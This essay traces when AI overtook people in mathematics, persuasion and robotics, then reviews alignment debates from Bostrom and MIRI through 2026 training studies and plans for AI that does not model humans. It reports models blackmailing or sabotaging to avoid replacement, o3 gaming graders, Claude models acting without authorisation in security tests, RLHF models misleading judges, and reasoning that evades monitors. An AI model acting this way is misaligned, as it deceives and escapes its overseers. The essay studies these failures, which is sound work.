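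Some of the proofs used existing techniques in unexpected places. The mathematician Roman Sauer's favourite trick was to replace one kind of geometric object with another from a different field. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Sauer describes finding that trick in the solutions to two unrelated problems.

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. He found it with Claude and released it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several proof checkers. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports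 that Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Because the proof was joint work, it is weaker evidence of what AI can do alone.

A machine can surpass the best mathematicians without being able to solve every problem it's given. Adamczewski and Bloom wanted a controlled test because companies usually announce their successes but not their failures. Bloom chose the Erdős problems that seemed hardest and most interesting, and the two turned them into 68 conjectures to prove or disprove. Five models each had one attempt at each conjecture, limited to 72 hours and $300. GPT-6 Astra settled 3% of the conjectures, and the other models settled none. The models had to write their proofs in Lean, so some may have found arguments that they couldn't formalize. All the problems were open, so even 3% is more than any human had managed.

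Persuasion complicates the second half of the guess. The models that beat champion debaters in text conversations were from the generation of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 Pro, the stronger version of GPT-5.4, still failed most of the Tier 4 problems. By that comparison, AI may have passed the best human persuaders slightly before it passed the best mathematicians. But nobody has measured how a leading mathematician would do on Tier 4, so a score of 38% might already have been better than any one person could manage.

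AI's lead over the best people is much larger in mathematics than in persuasion. The debaters caught up when the AI had to write at their speed and length. Slowing down an AI that proves the Riemann hypothesis wouldn't help mathematicians much, since they had already had 167 years to prove it. The persuasion result also covers one kind of conversation, while the October proofs cover most of the broad areas of mathematics. Mathematics was the first of these abilities in which AI passed the best people by a wide margin across a whole field, but AI had probably already passed them in another ability.

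Software is harder to place at this level. OpenAI calls Astra state-of-the-art at software engineering, but that compares it only with other models. Some of the physics problems required agents to write and run numerical programs, which is skilled work. The Riemann proof is also code, probably longer than all the Lean that people had ever written. But both tasks had an exact standard for success. Most software has users who can't say exactly what they want. Judging whether a program suits them, or whether other engineers can maintain it, is much less straightforward than checking a proof.

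### Why mathematics pulled ahead

The most likely reason is reinforcement learning with checkable answers. Checking an answer in mathematics or code takes little compute and no human labor, so a model can get an enormous amount of practice. Proof checkers such as Lean can check whole arguments as well as final answers.

Practising persuasion this way requires listeners, and in the 2025 persuasion study a real person took part in every conversation used to train the program that chose replies. A developer could use simulated listeners instead, but the model would then learn what persuades the simulation, even where real people would respond differently.

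Training a model to reason can even make it slightly worse at predicting people, as happened in the open models that Binz and colleagues compared.

The physics results fit this explanation. Agents did best where a problem had a definite answer, and Chandra and colleagues found them weakest at choosing problems, where no program can check whether the choice was good. Robotics shows that being able to check the result isn't enough. A camera can show whether a towel is folded, but each attempt at folding it takes real time, and a failed one can break something. Much of Figure's recent progress came instead from first training robots on a large collection of data on human behaviour. Robots with that training completed 56% of trials, compared with 9% for robots without it.

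The order is easy to explain in hindsight. In *On being wrong about AI*, the computer scientist Aaronson admits that he failed to foresee language models, and adds that even now nobody understands deep learning well enough to predict which abilities will appear at which scale. The explanation based on checkable answers should have led people to predict in 2023 that mathematics was about to overtake persuasion, but few did.

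### How well could anyone predict people?

People are also partly unpredictable, which limits how accurate any predictor can be. Suppose that people answer a yes-or-no question twice, two weeks apart, and give the same answer 80% of the time. A perfect predictor might be right more than 80% of the time.

Imagine that everyone leans towards one answer and gives it with probability $m$ on each occasion. Someone's two answers agree if both follow the lean or both go against it, so

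$$m^2+(1-m)^2=0.8,\qquad m=\frac{1+\sqrt{0.6}}{2}\approx 0.887.$$

A predictor given the way each person leaned would be right about 89% of the time. Copying each person's earlier answers would be right only 80% of the time, because some of those answers went against the way the person leaned.

Now imagine instead that 60% of people never change their answer and the other 40% toss a coin each time. The share who repeat their answer is again

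$$0.6\times 1+0.4\times 0.5=0.8.$$

This time a perfect predictor gets everyone in the steady group right and half of the others, for a total of 80%. Other ways of spreading the inconsistency across people give results in between. So if people repeat themselves 80% of the time, the ceiling is from 80% to 89%, and narrowing it down requires asking the same people more than twice.

The ceiling also depends on what information the predictor has. If someone changed their answer because of a row with their boss that morning, a predictor with information about the row could have predicted the change. Much of what looks like chance in human behaviour is probably due to missing information of this kind. An AI given everyone's messages would have a higher ceiling than one given only a questionnaire.

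Current systems haven't reached these limits. On the same assumption of 80% consistency, the simulations that Park and colleagues built from long interviews would get 68% of answers right, 12 to 21 points below the ceiling. The limit matters more for the final column of the table. If the best human judges of character were right 78% of the time on a task with a ceiling of 80%, a perfect machine would score only two points higher. Each side would have to make about 3,300 predictions for that lead to be twice its standard error. Mathematics has no comparable ceiling, since there are always harder problems.

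### Who would mark a superhuman answer?

When Astra disagreed with the specialists about a physics problem, they could recheck the calculation to see who was right. Most tests of social insight can't be checked this way, because the right answer to a question about irony or hurt feelings is usually the one that people agree on. A machine that understood the characters better than the examiners would therefore lose marks wherever its answers differed from theirs.

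Persuasion has an entry in the last column because researchers could measure its effect on listeners. Similar tests are possible for other social skills, such as predicting which couples will separate or settling disputes that professional mediators couldn't, but they are slow, and some would be unethical. Until somebody runs them, AI's ability at a skill marked "no agreed test" could be superhuman or mediocre. Part of the apparent lead of mathematics may therefore be due to its being easier to measure.

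### Chess, Go and other machines that do one thing

Someone could object that machines passed people long before any date in the table. A chess computer beat the world champion in 1997, a Go program beat one of the world's best players in 2016, and AlphaFold predicted the shapes of proteins far better than earlier methods in 2020. Pocket calculators had beaten everyone at arithmetic decades earlier.

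If systems like these count, technical abilities reached the highest level long before social ones, and the older view looks much better supported. A few social entries would also get earlier dates, since poker programs learned to bluff and Cicero reached a human level at Diplomacy in 2022, but they would still come after chess.

The table leaves out narrow programs, such as chess programs, because it is meant to show what a system good at science will also understand about people. For that purpose, the abilities have to occur in the same system, or at least in systems built in the same way, and a chess program can't do science or understand people. Narrow programs are more relevant to a historian who wants to know when machines of any kind first outdid people.

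### Comparing towels with theorems

The tests behind the table also differ in how they award success. Figure's robots got no credit for a partly finished job. According to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, a Chinese account of the trials, tidying the living room meant putting away all 13 to 15 toys, and a single intervention for safety counted as a failure. A robot that dealt with each toy correctly 96% of the time would put away all 14 in only

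$$0.96^{14}\approx 56\%$$

of trials. Scored toy by toy, the same robot would seem nearly as good as a person. In contrast, OpenAI could give its model 4,000 open problems and publish results on the 372 where it made progress, and nobody thought worse of it for the rest.

The tests also differ in their budgets and human opponents. The debaters had conversations of about 14 minutes, while Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each October result cost $100 to $1,000 in computing. There is no common scale for comparing skill across these tests, and choosing a different test could easily move a date by a year.

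Testing the same model on several abilities avoids part of this problem. GPT-4 did as well as people on false-belief stories and as well as pooled experts on survey experiments, but it couldn't multiply reliably. Those results hold whichever dates are chosen. Only a very generous scoring rule would move household robotics out of last place, since people would still have to watch the robot. The order of persuasion and research mathematics in 2026 is much less certain, because only a few months separate them and their tests have almost nothing in common.

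## If AI understands our values before it is powerful, is alignment easier?

The knowledge of people that lets an AI deceive them might also help make it safe. Alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue what people want, looks easier if a model can tell good outcomes from bad ones before it is powerful enough to do much damage. One influential argument from the 2000s and 2010s implied that this knowledge would come too late to help.

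### The argument from complex values

The argument appears in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and in essays by Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that works on the dangers of AI. Nobody stated it in exactly this form, but it comes to this:

1. Human values are complex, so nobody can write them out in full as a computer program.
2. An AI's builders have to write its goal before it understands those values. *(Depends on the order of abilities.)*
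3. An AI that comes to understand human values won't adopt them just because it understands them.
4. By the time it understands them, it is too powerful for people to correct. *(Depends on the order of abilities.)*
5. So the goal its builders wrote will be wrong, and it will stay wrong.

Bostrom's example is an AI whose final goal is "Make us happy". Programming languages have no word for happiness, so the programmers must define it in terms such as arithmetic and the contents of computer memory. Even if they manage this, the AI might stimulate the pleasure centers of everyone's brain with electrodes, or copy people's minds into computers and replay one minute of bliss in each of them forever. Bostrom grants that the AI may understand "that this is not what we meant", but its goal is to make us happy, not to do what the programmers had in mind.

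The AI would also resist having its goal changed, because with a new goal it would produce less of what it currently wants. Bostrom therefore warned that programmers couldn't put the problem off until the AI was clever enough to understand their intentions easily.

Small jobs can go wrong in the same way. Nate Soares of MIRI illustrated this in 2017 with the film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and ends up with a flood. Suppose the broom's goal is

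$$U=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the cauldron is full}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

and it always does whatever gives the highest expected value of $U$. If it is 99% sure that the cauldron is full, and one more bucket would make it 99.9% sure, the bucket is worth 0.009. The flood costs nothing, because Mickey left floods out of the formula, along with everything else he cares about.

### "The genie knows, but doesn't care"

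Richard Loosemore, a critic of these arguments, objected that an AI that couldn't tell the difference between pleasing people and drugging them would misunderstand most other things too, and so would never become powerful enough to be dangerous.

Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, answered in 2013 with the slogan "the genie knows, but doesn't care". He agreed that a superintelligence would know what we meant, probably better than we do. But he argued that people have to program the much weaker system it grows out of, and they can't ask the superintelligence how to do that because it doesn't exist yet.

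The genie in Bensinger's slogan cares very much about the goal in its program, and is indifferent only to what the programmers meant when they wrote that goal. So the builders need a good goal, and they need the AI to pursue that goal rather than some other one.

Bensinger also said that the order of abilities mattered. He called the problem urgent if people were likely to build "a decent artificial programmer" before "an excellent artificial ethicist". An AI needs to be good at programming to improve itself, and it can program well without knowing much about morality.

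### What Bostrom assumed

People still disagree about whether Bostrom's version relied on the same order. In *Varieties of Doom* (2025), an essay on the different ways AI could go badly, Pressman wrote that AIs will probably understand what we mean by our goals before they are superintelligent. He quoted Bostrom's passage about making us happy as an example of the opposite view. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where the essay appeared, objected that Bostrom says in the same passage that the AI may understand us perfectly well.

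Pressman replied that he meant an earlier moment, when the programmers choose the goal. If they had an AI that understood happiness well while it was still weak and correctable, he argued, they would use its understanding instead of writing their own bad definition. Since Bostrom expects them to write the bad definition, Pressman concluded that Bostrom must have expected AI to understand happiness only once it was too strong to change.

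Another participant noticed a gap in this inference. Human brains already contain a good understanding of happiness, and no programmer can copy it into code. Bostrom could have expected an AI to understand happiness early and still expected the programmers to have no way to use that understanding.

Habryka was right about the sentence Pressman quoted, and Pressman chose it badly. But Pressman probably interprets the book as a whole better, since Bostrom's warning against waiting makes most sense if an AI comes to understand our values at about the time it starts to resist correction. Pressman thinks early understanding has turned alignment from a problem nobody knew how to begin on into one that is "merely tricky", though he doesn't conclude that it will happen by itself.

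### Asking GPT-4 what is good

In 2023 the researcher Matthew Barnett argued that GPT-4 had made one part of alignment, value specification, easier than MIRI had led people to expect. Value specification is the problem of giving an AI a usable statement or function that identifies which outcomes people would judge good. Anyone could describe an outcome to GPT-4 and ask whether it was good, and Barnett thought its answers were nearly as reliable as an average person's. It also tended to do what users meant, even when they had worded the request badly. GPT-4 would not make the mistake of Yudkowsky's imagined wish-granting machine, which gets your mother away from a burning building by hurling her out of it.

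Barnett's point was that people can access GPT-4's understanding of human values by asking it questions. A superintelligence might understand our values but lie or keep quiet, which would leave its builders no better off. In principle, GPT-4's builders could use its answers as the missing formula and have another system aim for whatever GPT-4 rates highly. Barnett didn't say that GPT-4 cared about human values. He also didn't say that MIRI had expected a superintelligence to be ignorant of them, though many people took him to mean that.

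He had evidence that MIRI once thought such a formula would be hard to get. In 2016 Soares wrote that safely extracting someone's preferences from a model of that person would be "no easy task". In the *Fantasia* talk, Soares separated specifying the right objective from making the AI pursue it, and treated both as critical.

### MIRI's reply

Yudkowsky replied that he had never thought, since 1996, that it would be hard to get a superintelligence to predict what people would approve of. He thought it was hard to get human values into an AI's preferences, which he said is different from getting them "into the AI's predictive model". He thought a good predictive model would help but wouldn't remove the main obstacle, and compared it to low-friction ball bearings in a perpetual motion machine.

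Older texts support him. In the discussion *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, a participant describes Yudkowsky's view of an AI that puts everyone on a drip of pleasure-giving drugs. The AI hears and understands people's protests, but they don't change what it does. Soares pointed out that the summary of his paper on value learning had said that a machine could understand its designers' intentions without acting on them.

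These texts don't refute Barnett, because MIRI could have thought that specifying values was hard and that making an AI care about them was even harder. Its writings suggest that it thought both.

A better objection from one of Barnett's critics was that a short program could dial a random phone number and ask whoever answered what was good. That would also be a usable source of human judgement, but nobody thinks it would solve alignment. Others replied that a stranger on the phone is slow and knows nothing about the situation, whereas a language model could be part of the system and share all its knowledge. This is a good reply, because developers can consult a model millions of times during training, which they couldn't do with strangers. But the phone example still shows that having the right answers available isn't enough, because something also has to make the AI act on them.

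MIRI's defenders also explained why an AI should gain knowledge more easily than it comes to care about people. Training corrects false beliefs because they lead to bad predictions, but an AI can predict the motions of stars equally well whether or not it cares about people. A critic objected that developers decide what training rewards, so they can penalise cruelty just as they penalise mistakes. Developers can do this, but the penalty depends on what the AI does, and an AI with some other goal may behave well only because good behaviour scores well. Højmark and colleagues found something close to this in o3, which kept or broke its promises depending on what it believed the grader wanted.

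It is also hard to say what would count as evidence that a model cares about what people want. Some people who sided with Barnett asked how anyone could know that GPT-4 was only predicting what people wanted and did not also want it. Experiments like the one on o3 give a partial answer. They test only how a model behaves, but caring that shows in behavior may be the only kind that matters for safety.

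### Language before science

Bensinger conceded in 2023 that he and Yudkowsky hadn't predicted that AI would reach the language skills of GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early, for example "before it can match humans in general science ability". He called this an update to some of their models of AI. But he denied that it made alignment easy, because MIRI had never thought poor language skills were a large part of what made alignment hard.

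A commenter called gallabytes thought this missed the point, because everybody agreed that MIRI had expected a superintelligence to understand people. "The dispute is entirely about the things that you encounter before superintelligence," gallabytes wrote, adding that the world had turned out to be more gradual than Yudkowsky expected.

Gallabytes was right about the logic. The argument from complex values only works if AI doesn't understand our values while it is still weak, and we can't tell whether MIRI believed that from quotations about what a superintelligence would know. How much AI's early understanding helps with alignment depends partly on how long AI has it before becoming powerful. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and in October 2026 AI still couldn't do all of a physicist's job, so AI could talk sensibly about values at least three and a half years before it matched scientists in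 general.

Bensinger asked for a concrete way good language skills would make superintelligence safer. One answer from gallabytes was to make AI systems think in writing, so that people can read their reasoning. Yudkowsky had already given language models a small point in their favour because English sentences might play a central part in their thinking, but he counted it as a large point against deep learning that nobody can see what goes on inside it.

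Written reasoning has proved useful, as it did with o3, but the advantage may be shrinking. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

### Ordinary judgements or idealised values?

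Part of the disagreement is over what "human values" means. Barnett meant the judgements ordinary people make. Yudkowsky often meant something closer to what he calls coherent extrapolated volition, which is roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. Anyone can sample ordinary judgements by asking people or GPT-4, but working out idealised values would take new moral ideas, which may be as hard to develop as new science.

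Soares said that the hard part of specifying values was always finding a goal that stays good when a very powerful system pursues it as far as it can, rather than knowing everyday things like calling an ambulance when Alice is in labour and your car has a flat tyre. He didn't think ordinary people could name such a goal directly. When Barnett asked what future models would fail at, Soares suggested training one only on text from before 1990 and asking it what superintelligent machines should do. He didn't expect the next generation of models to invent anything like extrapolated volition by themselves.

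But avoiding disaster doesn't obviously require idealised values. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky says that by "alignment" he means something more like "please don't disassemble literally everyone" than an exact match with human values. GPT-4 understands morality well enough to recognise that disassembling everyone would be bad. MIRI had also advised building an AI for one limited task, such as curing a disease without harming the patients, before attempting one that could run the world unsupervised. Barnett fairly pointed out that for limited tasks, most of what a specification needs is ordinary judgement about side effects.

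In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2025), who works on alignment at Anthropic, thinks most current models are "pretty well aligned". Asked to choose between the extrapolated, or idealised, values of Claude 3 Opus, a model from 2024, and those of a median human, he says it would be close and he'd probably pick Claude. This is an informed guess, since nobody can carry out the extrapolation, and he remains very worried about later systems. Still, his view is far from the fear that an AI would have no idea what people value.

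### Can a concept the AI understands become its goal?

Developers no longer try to define happiness in code. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes in ordinary English the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for its models. Anthropic uses the text to train models that have already learned from pretraining what its words mean. Researchers can test whether such models come to act on the values or only know about them.

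The best evidence comes from Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*. They used invented dilemmas in which a model can reach its goal, or avoid being replaced, by doing something wrong. It might blackmail an engineer, sabotage a rival's research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4, released in 2025, took the bait in 22% of cases on average. The researchers then tried several kinds of extra training:

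| Extra training | Amount of text (tokens) | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with the AI reasoning about its ethics | about 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to people who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on the examples in the second row made surprisingly little difference, even though they all showed the right behaviour in situations very like the test. Explaining the reasons for that behaviour helped much more. In the last row, a user asks whether to bend the rules for a reasonable end, and the AI, which faces no temptation itself, gives thoughtful advice. Training on these conversations worked as well as training on 28 times as much text that closely resembled the test.

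Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the advice. It drafted an answer, read the relevant part of the constitution, and rewrote the answer to fit. Without the rewriting step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19% instead of about 1%. So a model that blackmailed people in the tests could also write the advice that nearly eliminated such behaviour. This is close to the use Barnett had in mind, where the model's understanding of good conduct supplies a specification that its builders don't have to write out case by case.

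Good behaviour on one test may not extend to others. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on the advice conversations reduced misbehaviour in separate audits, which cover a much wider range of situations, but training on imitations of the test didn't. The released models showed the same difference. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on imitations, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved far more often in unfamiliar situations than Claude Opus 4.5, which wasn't trained on them.

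After models were trained on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs, their blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, even though none of the stories concerned blackmail. Models that remembered more of the constitution also tended to blackmail less. In this setting, knowing about good values and acting on them went together. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning aimed at preventing harm.

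But the models gave somewhat different answers to "what does Claude think?" and "what do you think?", and even Claude Opus 4.5 did. Claude Sonnet 4 also behaved worse when the AI in the dilemma had a different name. Apparently it had learned a good deal about how a character called Claude behaves but didn't always treat that character as itself. Bensinger's genie has the same problem in a more extreme form.

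In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) provide evidence that understanding shapes what a model learns from its training. They gave models documents discussing the values the models were meant to have, then trained them on examples of good behaviour. Two models trained on the same examples could end up with different values, depending on which documents they had been given first.

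### How far the training carries

Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what goes on inside models, gave a less encouraging assessment. Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues searched for the methods that carried over best, and found that the obvious one carried over badly. They acknowledge that they worked mainly with small and medium-sized models and tested a finite set of situations, and they don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat where training rewards cheating.

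Events in the summer of 2026 support the gloomier view. In three incidents during security tests, Claude models got into real computer systems without permission, and in a fourth, at the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. The testers had deliberately switched off the safeguards against hacking. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security, but also to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. A model that rationalises an action probably has some idea that people would object to it. If so, these models understood what people would want but gave it too little weight when they had a task to finish.

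The evidence is more encouraging for faults that researchers can measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to fix ten known faults, including deception and flattery. Their best fixes also worked on tests the agents hadn't targeted, in long conversations designed to bring out bad behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These fixes beat the methods that 28 experienced researchers developed in up to eight hours each. But all ten faults already had public tests, whereas the incidents of 2026 were worrying partly because nobody had a test for them in advance.

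These results suggest that an AI's knowledge of human values can affect what it wants. With fairly little effort, developers can get a concept the AI understands to guide at least some of its behaviour, though not yet in every situation.

### What happens under strong optimisation

Even a very good model of human judgement makes some mistakes, and a powerful optimiser is likely to find them. Suppose that one in 10,000 of the plans a judge approves is really a disaster, which the judge mistakes for something wonderful and scores above every good plan. If an AI thinks of $N$ approved plans and carries out the one with the highest score, the probability of disaster is

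$$1-(1-0.0001)^N.$$

This is about 0.1% with ten plans and about 99.995% with 100,000, even though the judge is equally accurate in both cases and much more accurate than any person. "About as good as a human" may therefore be a high enough standard for an assistant that considers a handful of options, but far too low for a superintelligence.

The danger comes from choosing the plan with the highest score. An AI that picked an approved plan at random would keep the risk at 0.01%, no matter how many plans it thought of. Yudkowsky would like an AI to value something like this, along with having little impact and letting people correct it. He doubted that language models could learn such values from text, because these values play no part in ordinary human life. One commenter replied that people have written about them at length, so a model can at least learn what they mean. Getting the model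 to care about them is again a separate problem.

A goal can also fail because the AI's situation changes, as in the treacherous turn. An early comment on Bensinger's essay describes an AI whose trainers press a reward button whenever it behaves morally. Once it is strong enough, it turns everything it can reach into machinery for pressing the button.

Carlsmith (2025) argues in *Giving AIs safe motivations* that an AI's motives have to be safe even where it could go rogue and succeed. Nobody can test this directly, because an AI that failed the test would have succeeded in going rogue. Developers have to watch how it behaves when it can't do much harm and infer how it will behave when it can. If training often fails to carry over from one ordinary situation to another, they have little reason to trust it to carry over between these two situations, which differ much more.

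### Which premises fall and which stand

Human values are still complex, but that no longer means somebody has to write them down. Builders now do most of their work on an AI's character after pretraining, when it already knows roughly what people care about, so they don't have to choose a goal before the AI understands those values.

Reinforcement learning still has the old difficulty, however. A grader that checks whether code works is a goal written as a program, and it leaves out honesty just as Mickey's formula leaves out floods. The late version of o3 knowingly exploited that omission. As developers rely more on checkable rewards, more of an AI's training depends on such formulas, regardless of what the AI understands.

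So far, AI has come to understand us while people can still correct it, contrary to the premise that it would be too powerful by then. For example, Anthropic found that its models would blackmail people and trained later ones not to. Early understanding gives people time to make such corrections, but only until some AI can prevent them, and nobody knows how long that will be.

MIRI was right to insist that understanding our values doesn't by itself make an AI care about them. But it no longer follows that the goal its builders give it must be wrong and stay wrong, though that could still turn out to be true.

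So alignment is easier than the old argument implied, but how much easier depends on how much of the problem was specification, or choosing what to aim for. Soares puts that part at less than a fifth. If he is right, more than four fifths would remain even if language models had solved specification completely. But he may divide the problem too sharply, since Claude's knowledge of good values also helped make it act on them.

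## Safety plans that kept AI ignorant of people

Knowledge of people helps an AI recognise a good outcome, but it can also help the AI manipulate them. Some researchers therefore proposed building AI that excelled at science and engineering but knew as little as possible about the people it worked for.

### The behaviorist genie

Yudkowsky's version was the behaviorist genie. A genie here is an AI that carries out limited tasks for its users, and behaviorists were psychologists, such as B. F. Skinner, who avoided talking about what goes on in people's minds. *Behaviorist genie*, an entry on Arbital, a website where Yudkowsky set out many of his ideas, describes an AI that understands matter and technology extremely well but models minds only in ways its builders have approved. Such an AI might be able to invent and deploy nanotechnology, according to Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*.

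An AI like this would have trouble deceiving its programmers. It would also be unlikely to commit what Bostrom calls mind crime, which means mistreating a model of a person so detailed that the model itself can suffer. Since it couldn't think much about minds, including its own, it would find it harder to redesign itself.

The entry sketches two ways to build such a genie. If the genie can rewrite itself, it would need an internal detector for when a problem is turning into one about minds, and it would then switch to an approved, simplified model. If it can't, it would run on algorithms its builders fully understand, and they would take care never to give it much ability to model people.

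Both designs are demanding. The detector has to flag the AI for modeling anything that people have even partly affected, which includes a great deal. To predict when a factory will deliver a part, for instance, an AI may have to predict whether the workers will strike. The other design requires people to approve each new subject the AI thinks about, which could become unmanageable if the AI tries to model a new human activity every second.

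Yudkowsky acknowledged the drawbacks. An AI that can't think about minds can't help work out what people value, so its builders lose some of the most obvious ways to tell it what they want, even for limited tasks. They would still have to solve most of the problem of making it accept correction. The idea was attractive because few other restrictions seemed likely to make an AI safer while leaving it able to do something important.

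Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher known for his work on training AI with human feedback, wrote the objection that appears under the entry on Arbital. He thought the idea was unlikely to matter and deserved little attention while more urgent problems remained. He would be shocked if people gave up so much usefulness for safety, since that seemed to require both a very well-coordinated group or world and the failure of every reasonable alternative. He also doubted that the restriction would help much. In his view, if an AI is under control until it starts thinking about people, something is already deeply wrong with it, and the fault will probably cause trouble some other way.

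The point about usefulness has held up well, since the most widely used AI systems are chatbots, which would be nearly useless without some understanding of their users. His other point is less convincing. Ignorance wouldn't fix a hidden fault in an AI, but it could give people time to find it, because a faulty AI is easier to catch if it doesn't know what its overseers check.

### The transit system

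Ramana Kumar of DeepMind and Scott Garrabrant of MIRI made a fuller case in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019). They imagined asking a very capable AI to design the mass transit system for a new city. Its builders aren't certain it is safe, so they first run it on data about invented cities, some of them outlandish. The designs look reasonable and come with supporting arguments and figures. Should the builders let it design the real system?

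Kumar and Garrabrant thought the answer depended partly on whether the AI models people. If it models only transit, a design that looks good probably is good, because the AI had no other way to make it look good. If it also models its judges' preferences, it may have produced a design that pleases them more than it helps the city. They wanted human evaluation to be an independent audit, a check that the AI hasn't tailored its output to pass. They compared the problem to an exam, where a score is a less reliable measure of knowledge if the student studied past papers instead of the subject.

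Bayes' rule shows how much this matters. Suppose that half of all designs are good and that the judges like 90% of the good ones. They also like some bad designs, and they like more of them when the AI knows how to please them:

| | AI knows only transit | AI also knows what pleases the judges |
|---|---|---|
| Good designs that look good | 90% | 90% |
| Bad designs that look good | 20% | 70% |
| Chance that a design that looks good is good | 82% | 56% |

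Out of every 100 designs by the AI that knows only transit, the judges approve 45 good ones and 10 bad ones, so their approval raises the chance that a design is good from 50% to 82%. For the other AI, they approve 45 good ones and 35 bad ones, so the chance rises only to 56%.

But this comparison assumes that both AIs are equally good at designing transit, and the one that understands passengers might well be better. If 80% of its designs were good, 84% of those that looked good would be good, slightly more than for the AI that knows only transit. The city would get a better transit system on average, but it would be relying mainly on its earlier trust in the AI, which the audit was supposed to test.

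An ignorant AI doesn't completely avoid the problem, as Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge. When engineers reject a bad design, they change the AI and try again, and this favours designs whose flaws they miss. Suppose an AI produces only bad designs, each with a 20% chance of fooling the judges. The chance that at least one of ten attempts gets through is

$$1-0.8^{10}\approx 89\%.$$

Kumar and Garrabrant thought this pressure was weaker than the pressure inside an AI that models its judges, because an AI can test ideas against its model of them far more often than engineers can inspect a design.

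### When an AI learns what its judges accept

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured something close to this. They had a small language model answer questions about long passages by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. They then trained it to satisfy a program that imitated human judges. Nobody told it to mislead anyone. People who had three minutes for each question, and earned more for judging correctly, decided whether its answers were right:

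| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers that people accepted | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Judgements that were mistaken | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Accepted answers that were right, if half of all answers were right | 57% | 42% |

The last row is an estimate. If half the answers were right, the overall error rate is the average of the error rates for right and wrong answers. Before training, people would therefore have rejected 44.8% of the right answers and accepted 55.2%. The share of accepted answers that were right would be

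$$\frac{55.2}{55.2+41.0}\approx 57\%.$$

The same calculation gives 42% after training. On these figures, human approval had become a sign that an answer was more likely to be wrong. The model's answers were hardly more accurate than before, but it had learned to cherry-pick evidence and sometimes invent it.

The estimate is rough, partly because Wen and colleagues measured the first row only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Judges given more than three minutes would also have caught more mistakes. Still, if a small model could weaken an audit this much, the worry about very capable systems seems reasonable.

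A second experiment, on programming, complicates the case for keeping AI ignorant. The researchers had noticed that people usually checked a program with a few simple tests, so they rewarded a model for passing the two simplest tests available. The reward didn't describe people at all, but the share of faulty programs that people accepted still rose by 18.3 percentage points. An AI that knows nothing about its auditors can therefore spoil an audit if its developers trained it on the same sort of check that the auditors use.

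### Bugs that depend on knowing people

Kumar and Garrabrant also worried about ordinary programming mistakes. A bug might, for example, make an AI aim for the reverse of its goal. An AI meant to solve puzzles would then fail to solve them, but one meant to give people what they want would give them what they most dislike.

OpenAI once had a bug like this while training GPT-2, an early language model, on human ratings. A change to the code reversed the reward, but the same bug also kept the model's sentences fluent. Raters had been told to give sexually explicit text very low scores, so the model learned to write nothing else. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when training had finished. The model could produce bad text so reliably because it had good information about what people didn't want.

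A more capable AI might also use its knowledge to hide what it was doing or to find weaknesses in its overseers' security. Kumar and Garrabrant thought that a small error in an AI's design could turn modeling people into manipulating them. Even if an AI had learned our values correctly, someone who wanted to control it could threaten the things it cared about.

They didn't consider these arguments decisive. Hardly anyone was doing practical research on AI without human models, and they wanted more of it alongside the usual kind.

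### STEM AI

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) described one such plan, called STEM AI. Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. They would also use transparency tools to check that the model's internal processing dealt with nothing else.

Hubinger, then at MIRI, expected a model that thought only about science to be much worse at tricking people than one with detailed knowledge of how they behave. It could still be extremely valuable, since better predictions of how proteins fold might help cure major diseases. But this restriction might not be enough, because the model could build another model that thought about other things.

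Hubinger also saw that STEM AI would be bad at helping with alignment. Researchers hope that early AI systems will help make later ones safe, and this was the only one of his eleven proposals that couldn't be used that way, since aligning an AI with people requires thinking about people. It might even make matters worse by producing technology that made powerful AI easier to build but no easier to align. It could possibly contribute by working on copying human brains into computers, though Hubinger was unsure whether that would help.

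### How people get back in

An AI that knows nothing about people is hard to direct. Kumar and Garrabrant suppose that someone has built one that can prove any theorem or assemble any object atom by atom. Its users would still have to turn "make the future better" into a series of exact technical problems, without help from any AI that understands what they mean. They would probably leave out much of what people care about.

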